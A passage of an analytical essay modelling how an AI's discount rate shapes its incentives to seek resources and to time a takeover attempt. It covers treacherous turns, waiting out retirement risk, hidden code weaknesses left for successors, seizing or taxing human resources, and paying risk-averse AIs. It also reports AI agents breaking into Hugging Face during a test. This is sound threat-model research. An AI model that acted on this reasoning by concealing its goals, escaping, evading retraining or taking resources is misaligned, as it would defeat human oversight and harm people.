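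When resources earned 5% a year, the AI with a 10% discount rate gradually spent almost everything it had. If AIs and robots could instead build more computers and robots so quickly that the economy doubled every year, even an agent with a 50% discount rate would gain by investing. It would value two units next year as much as 1.33 units now.

The table shows what would happen to three agents' resources. As before, each doubling of a year's spending gives an agent the same additional benefit.

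| Agent's discount rate | Resources after ten years, with 5% growth | Resources after ten years, with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times the original | 840 times |
| 10% | 0.63 times | 395 times |
| 50% | 0.03 times | 18 times |

The agent with the 50% rate spends a third of its resources every year in both economies. In the slow economy it ends up with almost nothing, while in the fast one it becomes 18 times richer. Someone who watched it only in the slow economy might wrongly conclude that it would never accumulate much.

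The same comparison applies to single investments. Resources that grow eightfold have doubled three times, so an agent should wait for them if their value to it would halve fewer than three times during the delay. More generally, if an investment multiplies resources by m after a delay D, it is worthwhile for any agent with a half-life longer than

D / log₂ m

This assumes that the agent values every unit of resources equally and can't use any of them while it waits. These examples are invented:

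| Investment | Return | Delay | Worthwhile if the half-life is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more computers | 10 times | 1 hour | 18 minutes |
| Building a factory | 3 times | 5 years | 3.2 years |
| Settling another star system | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 years | 50 years |

An agent with a half-life of one day would want the computers but reject the factory and the star system. An agent that discounts at 2% a year, with a half-life of 35 years, would reject only the star system, and one that discounts at 1% a year would want all three. Grace notes an exception for agents whose goals are easy to satisfy, which might have no use for a million times as much of anything.

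Impatience is sometimes a reason to seek resources. Suppose an agent has a calculation that will take 24 hours on its one computer. If it first spends an hour getting nine more computers, it will finish after 3.4 hours. The more impatient the agent is, the more of the result's value it would lose by working on one machine. An agent that doesn't discount at all has no reason to care when the calculation finishes, as long as it does finish.

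Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so the agent has no reason to do either. But if someone had left a fast car outside with the keys in it, taking the car might get the milk there sooner. An agent with an urgent goal can therefore still have reason to gain resources if it can do so quickly.

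### How far into space would a discounter look?

The discount rate makes the biggest difference to whether an agent wants resources in space. If it expands outwards from Earth at a constant speed, it can reach everything inside a growing sphere, so its resources increase roughly with the cube of time. Suppose that what it achieves each year is proportional to the resources it has reached. The weight it gives to year t is then proportional to

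t³ / (1 + r)^t

In year t, the resources grow by a fraction of about 3/t, which is 30% in year 10 but only 2% in year 150. After that, an agent with a 2% discount rate loses more to discounting each year than it gains from growth, so it gives the most weight to about year 150. Faster spacecraft would not change this date, because they would increase the agent's resources by the same proportion in every year.

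| Discount rate | Year with the most weight | Year by which 99% of the total weight has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 25 |
| 10% | 31 | 105 |
| 2% | About 150 | About 500 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 10,000 |
| 0% | None | None |

An agent that doesn't discount the future has no such limit. For as long as it can keep expanding, each year matters more to it than the one before. It could therefore accept enormous losses today for a tiny increase in its chance of controlling distant galaxies, while the agent with the 2% rate would hardly care about those galaxies.

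The agent with the 50% rate would have little interest in other stars. In seven years, even a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could reach only a few of them. The cube rule also assumes that matter is evenly spread, which it isn't over such short distances.

A lack of interest in distant galaxies doesn't make the 2% agent safe for people. Its expansion would start from Earth and the rest of the solar system, and 150 years is plenty of time to use the resources there. If it valued nothing that humans value, it could use those resources in ways that harm us.

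The cube rule also means the economy can't double every year for ever. Once growth falls below 50% a year, the agent with the 50% discount rate will no longer gain by investing. But ten years of doubling would already have made the economy about a thousand times larger.

### Would an impatient agent leave people alone?

An agent that gains little from waiting might still take resources that people need. Thorstad discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of a simple universe divided into regions of bits. An agent values the number of ones, giving more weight to some regions than to others. It can destroy a one anywhere to gain a unit of energy, and use that energy to turn a zero into a one somewhere else. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, it will destroy the ones there whenever it can use the energy to improve another region.

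Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent doesn't discount, but we can add a discount factor γ. Suppose a one in the human region is worth h to the agent at every step, and a one elsewhere is worth w. If the new one appears a step after the old one disappears, and both would otherwise last for ever, the exchange is worthwhile when

γw > h

In this model, impatience protects people only if the agent already cares about them to some extent. An agent that gives no weight to the human region (h = 0) will strip it however impatient the agent is, unless γ is exactly zero. An agent that values ones in the human region half as much as ones elsewhere will leave them alone when γ is below 0.5.

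Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region the greatest weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is a fair criticism of the model as a prediction, though it assumes designers can reliably give an AI the values they choose. The model also leaves out people's resistance, which might take an impatient agent too long to overcome.

Smaller violations may take very little time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. An agent can have that aim without caring about anything that happens after the test. But a patient agent could have wanted the same information, so the break-in doesn't show that these agents were impatient.

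The claim that impatient agents are exempt from instrumental convergence is therefore too broad. Of the means on Bostrom's list, the one impatience most clearly discourages is developing technology that takes decades to become useful. Impatience has much less effect on an agent's motive to avoid an imminent shutdown or take resources it can use at once.

How much power an impatient agent would seek also depends on how quickly it could gain that power. Suppose an agent's discounting has a half-life of one month. If taking control of the world would take ten years, the agent would halve the value of the reward 120 times, leaving it almost no reason to begin. If a more capable agent with the same half-life could take control in a week, the delay would reduce the reward's value by only about 15%.

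## Would an AI wait for better odds or act early?

An AI that wanted to take over would also have to decide when to try. If it tried too soon, it would probably fail, and people could then delete or retrain it, but it might lose its chance by waiting too long.

In many accounts of AI takeover, the AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it, then turns on them. Researchers call this a "treacherous turn". In Yampolskiy's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the AI spends decades making itself useful to power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains while it gathers resources and trust. By the time it openly takes control, people depend on it too heavily to resist. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could wait this long because it may be functionally immortal. He adds that biologists and economists often see patience as a sign of intelligence.

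Neither point shows that an AI would wait for decades. An AI's intelligence doesn't determine its discount rate, and recent models have stayed in service for only a year or two. An AI that planned to wait for decades would have to escape its developer's control or be confident that its successors would share its goals.

### Can the AI count on another chance?

A contributor to an online discussion argued that even an AI that didn't mind waiting might have to hurry. Further training could change its goal, or its developers could abandon it for a better model. The AI would weigh the risk of being changed or replaced while it waited against how much its odds of a successful takeover would improve. The first takeover attempt might then come from an AI that was still worse than people at many tasks.

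The risk that training will change an AI's goal depends partly on whether the AI can protect that goal by performing well. If it would earn the same reward whatever its goal, training puts no particular pressure on the goal either to change or to stay the same. Carlsmith thinks the goal might drift, and hopes experiments can show whether it would.

One person replied that an AI has options besides attacking and hiding. It could negotiate, seek legal rights, or write in favour of its goals, and its writing might keep persuading people after the AI was deleted. This person thought an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try these first. The original contributor found this sensible, since a takeover is much less attractive when it is likely to fail.

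Another reader doubted that early systems would reason so consistently. Some might break out too early, and others might wait too long. A third reader expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success to be fairly rational. The second reader agreed that such an AI would understand the world well, but said it might still reason badly about its own future selves, because its training might never have tested this.

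These replies give reasons to doubt that an AI would attempt a takeover, or would time one well. But they don't refute the point that an AI can lose out by waiting even if it has no pure time preference.

### How long should it wait?

A simple model shows how the discount rate affects timing. Suppose an AI has nothing to lose, and let p(t) be its chance of success if it acts in month t. If an immediate, successful takeover is worth V to the AI, a plan to act in month t is now worth

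V × p(t) × e^(−rt)

where r is the AI's effective discount rate per month. Waiting increases this value as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > r

where p′(t) is how much the chance of success rises per month. The AI should wait while its odds grow proportionally faster than its discount rate, the same rule as for collecting any growing reward.

Suppose the chance of a successful takeover starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points a month, reaching 100% in month 18. Its proportional growth rate in month t is 1 / (t + 2), which falls from 50% a month at the start to 10% by month 8. The table shows the value of acting at three times, as a share of the value of a takeover today that is sure to succeed.

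| Effective discount rate | Act now (10% chance) | Act in month 8 (50% chance) | Act in month 18 (certain) | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a month | 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% | Now |
| 10% a month | 10% | 22% | 17% | Month 8 |
| 2% a month | 10% | 43% | 70% | Month 18 |

In this example, any AI with a rate below 5% a month waits until success is certain, because its odds rise steadily to 100%. Real odds would probably level off. If the chance of failure instead started at 90% and fell each month by about 5.4% of its current value, the AI with the 2% rate would act after 22 months, with a 74% chance of success. An AI with a rate of 0.1% a month would wait nearly six years, for a 98% chance. An AI with an effective rate of zero would never act, since another month would always improve its odds slightly.

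The model treats all sources of impatience alike. An AI with no pure time preference might still expect its developer to retire it at random, after 14 months on average. Its effective discount rate would then be about 7% a month, so if its odds rose steadily as in the table, its best time to act would be after 12 months, with a 70% chance of success. If training also eroded its goal by 10% a month, its best time to act would be just before month 4, with a 29% chance.

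A human-like pure time preference would matter far less than the risk of retirement. Adding a time preference of 5% a year to that risk would bring the attempt forward by less than a month. If the AI knew exactly when it would be retired and faced no other hazard, it would wait until just before that date.

Better defences could make an AI act sooner, because it would have less to gain by waiting. If they halved the monthly improvement in its odds to 2.5 percentage points, the AI with the 10% rate would act in month 6 with a 25% chance of success, instead of in month 8 with a 50% chance.

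### When is no attempt worth making?

An AI usually has something to lose. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith sets out what would make a takeover attempt rational for an AI. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and must consider plans that involve a takeover. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help. Finally, it must prefer its best takeover plan to its "best benign alternative", the best it could do without one. Carlsmith bases this comparison on five factors:

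- how much the AI values the best benign alternative
- how much it values the world it would control after a takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks success is
- how bad failure would be for it.

We can put these into a formula. Let S be the value of success, after subtracting anything the AI dislikes about the path to it. F is the value of failure and B is the value of never trying. An attempt is better than never trying only if

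p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to leave her normal life and go on the run, and if she failed, she could be arrested. Suppose she values life on the run with the money at 100, her present life at 60 and being caught at 0 (these numbers are invented). The theft would be worthwhile only if her chance of success were above 60%. If it will never rise above 50%, she should never try, however patient she is.

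The value of never trying also makes an AI wait longer. Call the break-even chance c. The AI enjoys the benefits of cooperating until it acts, so it gains only from the part of its chance that exceeds c. It should therefore act when

p = c + p′ / r

If c is 20% and the odds rise steadily, as in the table, the AI with the 50% monthly rate waits until month 4, when its chance of success is 30%. The one with the 10% rate waits until month 12, when its chance is 70%. The one with the 2% rate still waits for certainty. If the chance of success never exceeds 20%, none of them tries.

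The chance of success an AI would need before attempting a takeover can be tiny or close to 100%, depending on what the AI wants. Carlsmith imagines a model that expects to make a dozen paperclips in training or 10^70 after a takeover. If it values every paperclip equally, almost any chance of success is good enough. But if it wants only one paperclip and can make it now, a takeover would only let it check that the paperclip exists and make spares. Even a 1% risk that people would destroy the paperclip and shut the model down might be too much.

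Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume a takeover would be easy, so they can leave out what the AI would lose by failing. On that assumption, the AI would also have many methods to choose from and could avoid anything it disliked doing.

Commenters on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* disagreed about how much an AI would value cooperation. Matthew Barnett argued that war is costly and risky, and that other AIs would fight back too, so an AI might do better by accumulating wealth lawfully. Another commenter thought that the best benign alternative to takeover would be worth almost nothing to an AI whose values had no overlap with ours. Barnett's view implies that an AI would need a high chance of success to justify attempting a takeover, while the other commenter's view implies that a very low chance would be enough.

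The source of an AI's impatience also matters, because a successful takeover could end the threat of replacement but wouldn't remove pure time preference. Suppose a takeover would only let an AI carry on with its present work. An AI with a pure time preference of 91% a year would gain nothing. Now suppose another AI has the same 91% discount rate, but only 5 percentage points come from pure time preference and the other 86 come from the risk of replacement. Its future work is worth about 1.1 times a year's work if it cooperates, but 20 times a year's work if it can't be replaced. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should prefer attempting a takeover to cooperating whenever its chance of success exceeds 5.5%.

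### Would its goals reach as far as a takeover?

An AI could also be too impatient for a takeover to be worthwhile. Carlsmith considers a model trained in ten-minute episodes that wants gold coins over the next six months. If it can't escape or take over for at least a year, it has no reason to behave well now to get that chance. But if faster AI progress made a takeover possible in three months, the model could use it to get coins within the six months it cares about.

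Carlsmith thinks people who discuss scheming sometimes assume that an AI would care equally about all times and would give up a lot to control galaxies millions of years from now. He finds the reasons for expecting this fairly weak.

A takeover also has to leave the AI enough time to use its new power. Suppose immediate success would be worth ten times as much to the AI as never trying, but the attempt takes six months, during which the AI gets nothing. As before, failure leaves it with nothing.

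| Effective discount rate | Value of success, compared with never trying | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a month | 0.5 times | None |
| 10% a month | 5.5 times | 18% |
| 2% a month | 8.9 times | 11% |

The AI with the 50% discount rate would rather never attempt a takeover, even if success were certain. If a takeover paid off immediately and the AI had nothing to lose, the same rate would make it act at once. Impatience therefore leads to early attempts only when the AI expects a quick result.

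An impatient AI might attempt something smaller than a full takeover. Carlsmith suggests that some models might be satisfied just to escape, even if people stayed in charge and the models were active on the internet only briefly. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI might turn on its creators to gain more autonomy, or to defend itself against takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. These aims could be achieved sooner than a full takeover, so they would appeal to AIs with a wider range of discount rates.

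Some models would have no later opportunity of their own to wait for. Carlsmith imagines three generations of models trained a year apart, of which only the last can escape. The first model gains little by keeping its goal through training unless the last model helps achieve that goal. The last model might help because similar training gave both models similar goals, because the first model influenced its successors' training, or in return for the first model's help in escaping. If the first model expects none of these, it may pursue its goal openly, and training may then change that goal.

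Even a model that survives until a takeover might gain little from it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model at a second-tier company expects a widespread AI uprising in a few years. It could hide its goals until then and join in, but so many AIs with different goals would be competing for power that it might get none.

### Would overconfident AIs act first?

So far we have assumed that the AI knows its chance of success, but a real AI would have to estimate it. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) argues that before any AI can take over the world, there will be one that wrongly believes it can. AIs may become good at tasks that give them plenty of feedback, such as manipulating public opinion, well before they are good at fighting a war, which they can't practise in the same way.

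In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) simulated a thousand AIs secretly planning to attack. Each had to guess how many years of preparation it needed to reach a target such as an 80% chance of victory. The right answer was ten years, and the guesses averaged ten with a standard deviation of two. Most guesses were roughly right, but the most optimistic AI attacked first, typically after about 3.8 years.

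With only ten AIs, the first attack typically came after about 7.5 years. With three AIs, it sometimes came late enough to reach the target. In a separate simulation, developers released steadily better AIs over five years, and the time needed to prepare fell from ten years to one. The median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the early AIs had a head start and were the worst at judging their chances.

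titotal warns against taking these numbers seriously. The results also depend on each AI making its own independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, in which case the simulation with a thousand AIs would be no better a guide than one with a single AI.

In a discussion of *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, one reader doubted that the most overconfident AIs would be the first to make a serious attempt, because training should weed out AIs that misjudge their chances, such as those that lose money on the stock market. This would help if good judgement about shares carried over to takeovers. But an AI can learn from thousands of trades, whereas it may get only one attempt at a takeover.

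An AI could allow for its own errors by waiting until it seemed 99.999% certain to win, but titotal argues that not every AI would be so cautious, and that one with a sufficiently ambitious goal might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. A less capable AI might also be more desperate, because it has more reason to expect a better one to replace it.

### What warnings should we expect?

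In the waiting model, warnings vary greatly with the AI's discount rate. Imagine 100 separate worlds, each with one AI that has nothing to lose, knows its odds of success and would benefit immediately from a takeover. Each AI's chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points a month.

| Why the AI discounts | Effective rate | Failed attempts | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
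| Pure time preference | 50% a month | 90 | 10 |
| Pure time preference | 10% a month | 50 | 50 |
| Risk of retirement | 7% a month | 13 | 30 |
| Pure time preference | 2% a month | 0 | 100 |

The most impatient AIs usually fail, which would give people a warning. The AIs with the 2% rate give no warning, because their first attempt succeeds. The AIs at risk of retirement give few warnings, because developers retire more than half of them before month 12. Those developers might never learn that the AIs they replaced were planning a takeover.

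Sotala considers an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people. A feeble attempt could instead wrongly convince people that AIs aren't dangerous. titotal thinks people would react more strongly, and notes that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll.

One failed attempt might also provoke others. If people responded with a crackdown, other AIs would face a higher risk of replacement and might expect their odds of success to fall, so even patient ones could have reason to act immediately. titotal imagines dozens of apparently well-behaved AIs going rogue as soon as news of the first attempt breaks. The crackdown could then expose patient AIs while they were still weak enough to defeat, but people would have to deal with many attempts at the same time.

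If no AI attempts a takeover, the AIs may not want one, they may be so impatient that a takeover would take too long to be worthwhile, or they may be patient and waiting for better odds. Years without an attempt would be good evidence that no AI wants a quick takeover and will accept poor odds, but very weak evidence that no AI is waiting. To find a patient AI before it acts, developers would have to look for its preparations. For example, Carlsmith suggests that a model that can't escape might leave a hidden weakness in its developer's code for a later model to use.

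## Would a patient AI trade with humans or take what they have?

An AI strong enough to take whatever it wanted would still have to decide how much to take. A landlord who leaves a farmer enough to live on collects rent every year, instead of the single harvest a thief would get by emptying the farm. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this reasoning, which economists have used to explain bandits and dictators, to an AI that cares nothing for people. Thompson concludes that a patient AI would probably leave people enough to keep them working.

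### Stealing once or taxing for ever

In Thompson's main example, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people produce the zinc. The AI is too strong for anyone to punish, and people have nowhere to flee. In each period, the AI can pay for zinc, steal all of it, or "tax" people by taking some and giving nothing in return. It never chooses to pay, because taxing is always more profitable.

If the AI steals, it gets a large amount S in the first period. People then have less reason to produce zinc, so it gets only a small amount s in each later period. If it taxes, it gets a moderate amount T every period. With a discount factor of δ per period, the two plans are worth

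taxing: T / (1 − δ)

stealing: S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, we find that taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up now by taxing instead of stealing. The bottom is how far its income would fall after a theft.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5. The threshold discount factor is then 80/95, or about 0.84. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 200 and stealing at 145, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.8 values taxing at 100 and stealing at 120, so it steals. If a period is a year, the threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 19%. An AI as patient as people saving for old age would tax, but one with the average 33% discount rate from laboratory studies would steal.

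The threshold depends heavily on how much the AI could steal. If it could also seize people's land, buildings and machines, S might be 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold would then rise to 0.985, so only an AI with a discount rate below about 1.5% a year would choose not to steal.

In this model, even a patient AI taxes people rather than trading with them. Thompson compares it to an autocrat, or to a slave owner who provides food and healthcare because healthy people produce more. The AI might promise to limit its taxes, but only if the promise led people to produce enough extra zinc to make up for the taxes it gave up.

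Patience matters less when people have other defences. If people can punish theft, and punishing it leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI does better by trading, however impatient it is. If several equally strong AIs control different territories, people can flee from one that steals everything. The same formula then applies, where T is the most an AI can take without driving people away and s is what it could still take after they left.

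Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to survive, which leaves nothing worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance for zinc that people will produce later. It will do this if it values the later delivery more than the best other use of its effort. In the model, however, the AI can't take back its payment when it collects the zinc. An AI this strong presumably could, unless people had already used the payment up.

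### Would the AI be patient enough?

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He argues that nearly all of its existence would lie in the future, so it would have to give the future far more weight than a person does.

But a long life removes only one reason for discounting, the risk of dying first. An AI with a pure time preference of 50% a year would give 87% of its concern to the next five years even if it were certain to live forever, so in the example above it would steal. Thompson's argument is more convincing about hazards such as being retired. Developers soon retire today's models, but nobody could retire an AI that already dominated the world.

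His prediction reverses if the AI discounts by subjective time. Suppose its discount rate is 2% a year, low enough that it would tax people if it thought at human speed. People take just as long to mine zinc however fast the AI thinks, so a period is still one calendar year. At ten times human speed, the AI experiences ten years between tax payments. Its discount factor per period falls from 0.98 to 0.82, which is below the threshold, so it steals instead of taxing.

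### What if machines could replace people?

Thompson's model also assumes that people remain worth taxing. He defends this with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people can, its computing power might be worth more in engineering research, so it would leave the mining to them. This makes sense while computing power is scarce. But a patient AI could build more computers, and robots to do the mining. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

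We can test the assumption by giving the AI a third option. Suppose it can spend 400 now on machines that do people's work and yield 60 in every period, starting immediately. This is 40 more per period than it gets from taxing, so it prefers the machines to taxing when

40 / (1 − δ) > 400

which means a discount factor above 0.9. The table shows the value of each plan.

| Discount factor per period | Steal | Tax | Replace people | Best plan |
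|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 40 | −280 | Steal |
| 0.8 | 120 | 100 | −100 | Steal |
| 0.87 | 133 | 154 | 62 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 195 | 400 | 800 | Replace |
| 0.99 | 595 | 2,000 | 5,600 | Replace |

In this example, more patience protects people only up to a point. With yearly periods, an impatient AI with a discount rate above 19% steals from people, a more patient one with a rate between 11% and 19% taxes them, and the most patient, with a rate below 11%, replaces them.

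The range of discount factors for which taxing is the AI's best plan could easily disappear. If the machines cost less than about 253, taxing would not be the best plan at any discount rate. An AI that no longer needs people's work also has less reason to leave their existing goods alone. If it could seize the 100 while installing the machines, taxing would be best only for discount factors between 0.84 and 0.87. But if the machines cost 4,000, an AI would need a discount factor above 0.99 to prefer them to taxing.

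An AI could replace people without killing them. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, and thinks it would have little reason to steal from them. It might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and he suggests people could pay it to stop. But that would work only if they owned something the AI wanted, which is doubtful if it can supply all its own needs.

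### Does a longer future favour peace?

Thompson's condition has the same form as the usual condition for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side can gain by cheating but then loses the other's cooperation. Suppose cooperating earns 3 in every round, while cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. A player does at least as well by cooperating if the discount factor is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5.

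Political scientists call the influence of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future". Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects the other to retaliate if attacked. The threat deters them only if both care enough about what happens later.

Fearon adds that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that agreement can be harder when they give more weight to the future. Each side then has more reason to hold out for a better deal, because the later benefits count for more. For example, suppose an AI could accept 40 units a year now, or refuse, get nothing for a year, and then be certain of getting 60 a year. If it refuses, it loses 40 units in the first year and gains an extra 20 in every later year, so it will refuse if its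 discount factor is above 2/3. If people are equally patient and also hold out, neither side gets anything in the meantime.

Fearon describes delays in reaching agreement. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) makes the stronger claim that war becomes more likely the more important the future is. In their model, a side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, so the rewards of winning a war compound. A peaceful settlement shares what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can therefore break out even if both sides are rational and neither is mistaken about the other.

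An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI and humanity share 100 units a year equally, and each spends 20 of its 50 on defences against the other, which leaves 30. A war would destroy everything they produced in the first year. After that, the winner would get all 100 units a year and have no enemy to guard against, while the loser would get nothing. If the odds are even, war is worth an average of 50 a year from the second year onwards. A side that doesn't mind risk will prefer war when

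50δ / (1 − δ) > 30 / (1 − δ)

or when its discount factor is above 0.6. Two patient sides could therefore both prefer to fight, while two impatient ones would go on paying for their defences. If neither needed defences, peace would be worth 50 a year to each, and war would never pay.

Two sides can settle instead of fighting. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom quote Brito and Intriligator's observation that both sides in a war would usually have done better if the expected loser had paid the expected winner. In the example, the two sides could agree to disarm and keep 50 each. But an agreement does little good if the stronger side can demand more next year. A side that expects to become weaker has reason to fight before that happens, and the more it cares about the future, the stronger that reason is. People facing a rapidly improving AI could be in this position, and so could an AI that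 expects a more capable rival.

### Would compromise be cheaper than conquest?

Matthew Barnett expects compromise to serve AIs better than conquest unless one of them is more powerful than everyone else combined, including the other AIs. In online debates, he has argued that AIs could become much richer than people just by selling their work, and that by the time they could easily defeat humanity, people would pose so little threat that AIs would have hardly any reason to do it. He compares people in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's goals.

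The discount rate determines whether a small gain is worth taking, because the AIs would bear the cost of a seizure once and benefit every year. Suppose that taking all human property would raise the AIs' income by only 0.01% a year, and that the fighting and disruption would cost them 1% of one year's income. They would need about a hundred years to recover the cost. The seizure would be worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 1%, so AIs with a rate of 5% would leave people alone. Barnett's argument is therefore weaker for very patient AIs, unless the cost of conflict is large or lasting.

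His argument about property rights works the other way. An AI that is powerful today may be obsolete tomorrow, so it has reason to support rules that protect the weak, just as people who expect to grow old have reason to oppose seizing the savings of everyone over 80. An AI would find this persuasive only if it cared about what might happen to it, or to its goals, after newer AIs overtook it, and a very impatient AI would not care.

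Critics of Barnett raised several objections:

- *AIs could make an exception for humans.* They could agree to take people's property and divide it among themselves while continuing to respect each other's. Barnett doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humanity.
- *AIs might obey the law only until they could safely break it.* A patient AI could plan a treacherous turn of this kind.
- *People might have nothing left to offer.* One critic thought the raw materials in cities would eventually be worth far more to AIs than human labour. Barnett replied that people could live on investments and pensions, as many retired people do now.
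- *AIs might not respect rules for their own sake.* Most people don't consider theft even when they could get away with it. If no AI had that restraint, AIs in the police or the courts would also break the rules whenever it paid. Barnett thinks people adopted property and contracts largely because they were useful, and that AIs would have similar reasons to adopt them.

Barnett's case is strongest for a period when many AIs with different goals compete and none can be sure of winning a conflict. It is less convincing for a later period when AIs make and enforce all the rules, because they could then change the rules about human property without weakening the protection of their own property.

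The two sides also disagreed about what would count as a bad outcome. One critic would consider it about as bad as a violent takeover if AIs lawfully acquired most of the resources in space. Barnett thought that anyone who calls this a catastrophe should make clear that people might still be far richer than they are now. Someone who cares equally about the next billion years has far more reason to share the critic's concern than someone who cares mainly about the next century.

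### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

People could try to make cooperation more attractive to AIs by paying them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. For example, a risk-averse AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI had goals its developers didn't intend, a modest payment might be enough to stop it rebelling.

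Patience and dislike of risk are separate traits. An AI could be willing to wait a century for a payment but unwilling to gamble on it, or willing to gamble but want the result today.

The paper's main example is an AI that values total wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first few hundred dollars matter a great deal to this AI. After that, extra money adds almost nothing, and its utility can never exceed 1. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate when

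0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. The size of the prize for a successful rebellion hardly matters, because the AI gets almost all the utility it can from the first thousand dollars. An AI that was neutral about risk would demand more than half the universe, even if it were sure that people would pay.

To separate the effects of risk and time, suppose a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of giving an AI $1 million worth of resources in twenty years. The table shows the certain payment today that the AI would value as much as the attempt.

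| Attitude to risk | Discount rate of 1% a year | Discount rate of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $410,000 | $150 |
| Averse, as in the paper's example | $69 | $64 |

Either impatience or risk aversion is enough to make this AI accept a small payment. But impatience has this effect only because the takeover is slow. If the $1 million arrived immediately, both risk-neutral AIs would demand $500,000, while both risk-averse ones would still accept $69.

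The discount rate has more influence on *when* people should pay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, *Risk-Averse AIs* converts the $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day, or into $633 if people pay it all after five years. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| AI's discount rate | Daily wage | Single payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1 cent | About $410 |
| 10% a year | 10 cents | $633 |
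| 50% a year | 44 cents | About $3,000 |
| 1,000% a year | $2.60 | About $63 million |

People can afford to pay wages to even an extremely impatient AI, but they can't afford to delay its payments. This matters for work that people can't judge immediately, such as AI safety research, which the paper suggests paying for once people can tell whether it was good. For a single action, such as an AI admitting that it has unintended goals, the paper recommends an early lump sum.

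A larger payment can make up for an AI's impatience, but not always for its doubt that people will pay. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it today, and that each year of delay lowers this chance by a fiftieth of its value. After one year the chance is just under 50%. The AI would then value a 50% chance of an immediate and enormously valuable takeover more than any delayed payment, because even unlimited wealth gives it a utility of only 1. A record of keeping promises would therefore do more than a generous offer to persuade this kind of AI to trade.

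The proposal has other limits. If each copy of a model cares only about its own pay, people will have to pay every copy. An AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 that it was almost certain to get away with, instead of working for a larger but less certain wage. Training might also fail to carry over from small gambles to a real chance of taking over the world, which developers can't safely offer as a test. The paper reports initial experiments in which language models trained on low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse when the stakes were enormous.

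Payment also can't deter an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. A patient AI might therefore accept wages for years and rebel once its odds of winning had improved enough. The paper proposes paying less powerful AIs during that time to reveal their goals and to help make later AIs safe.
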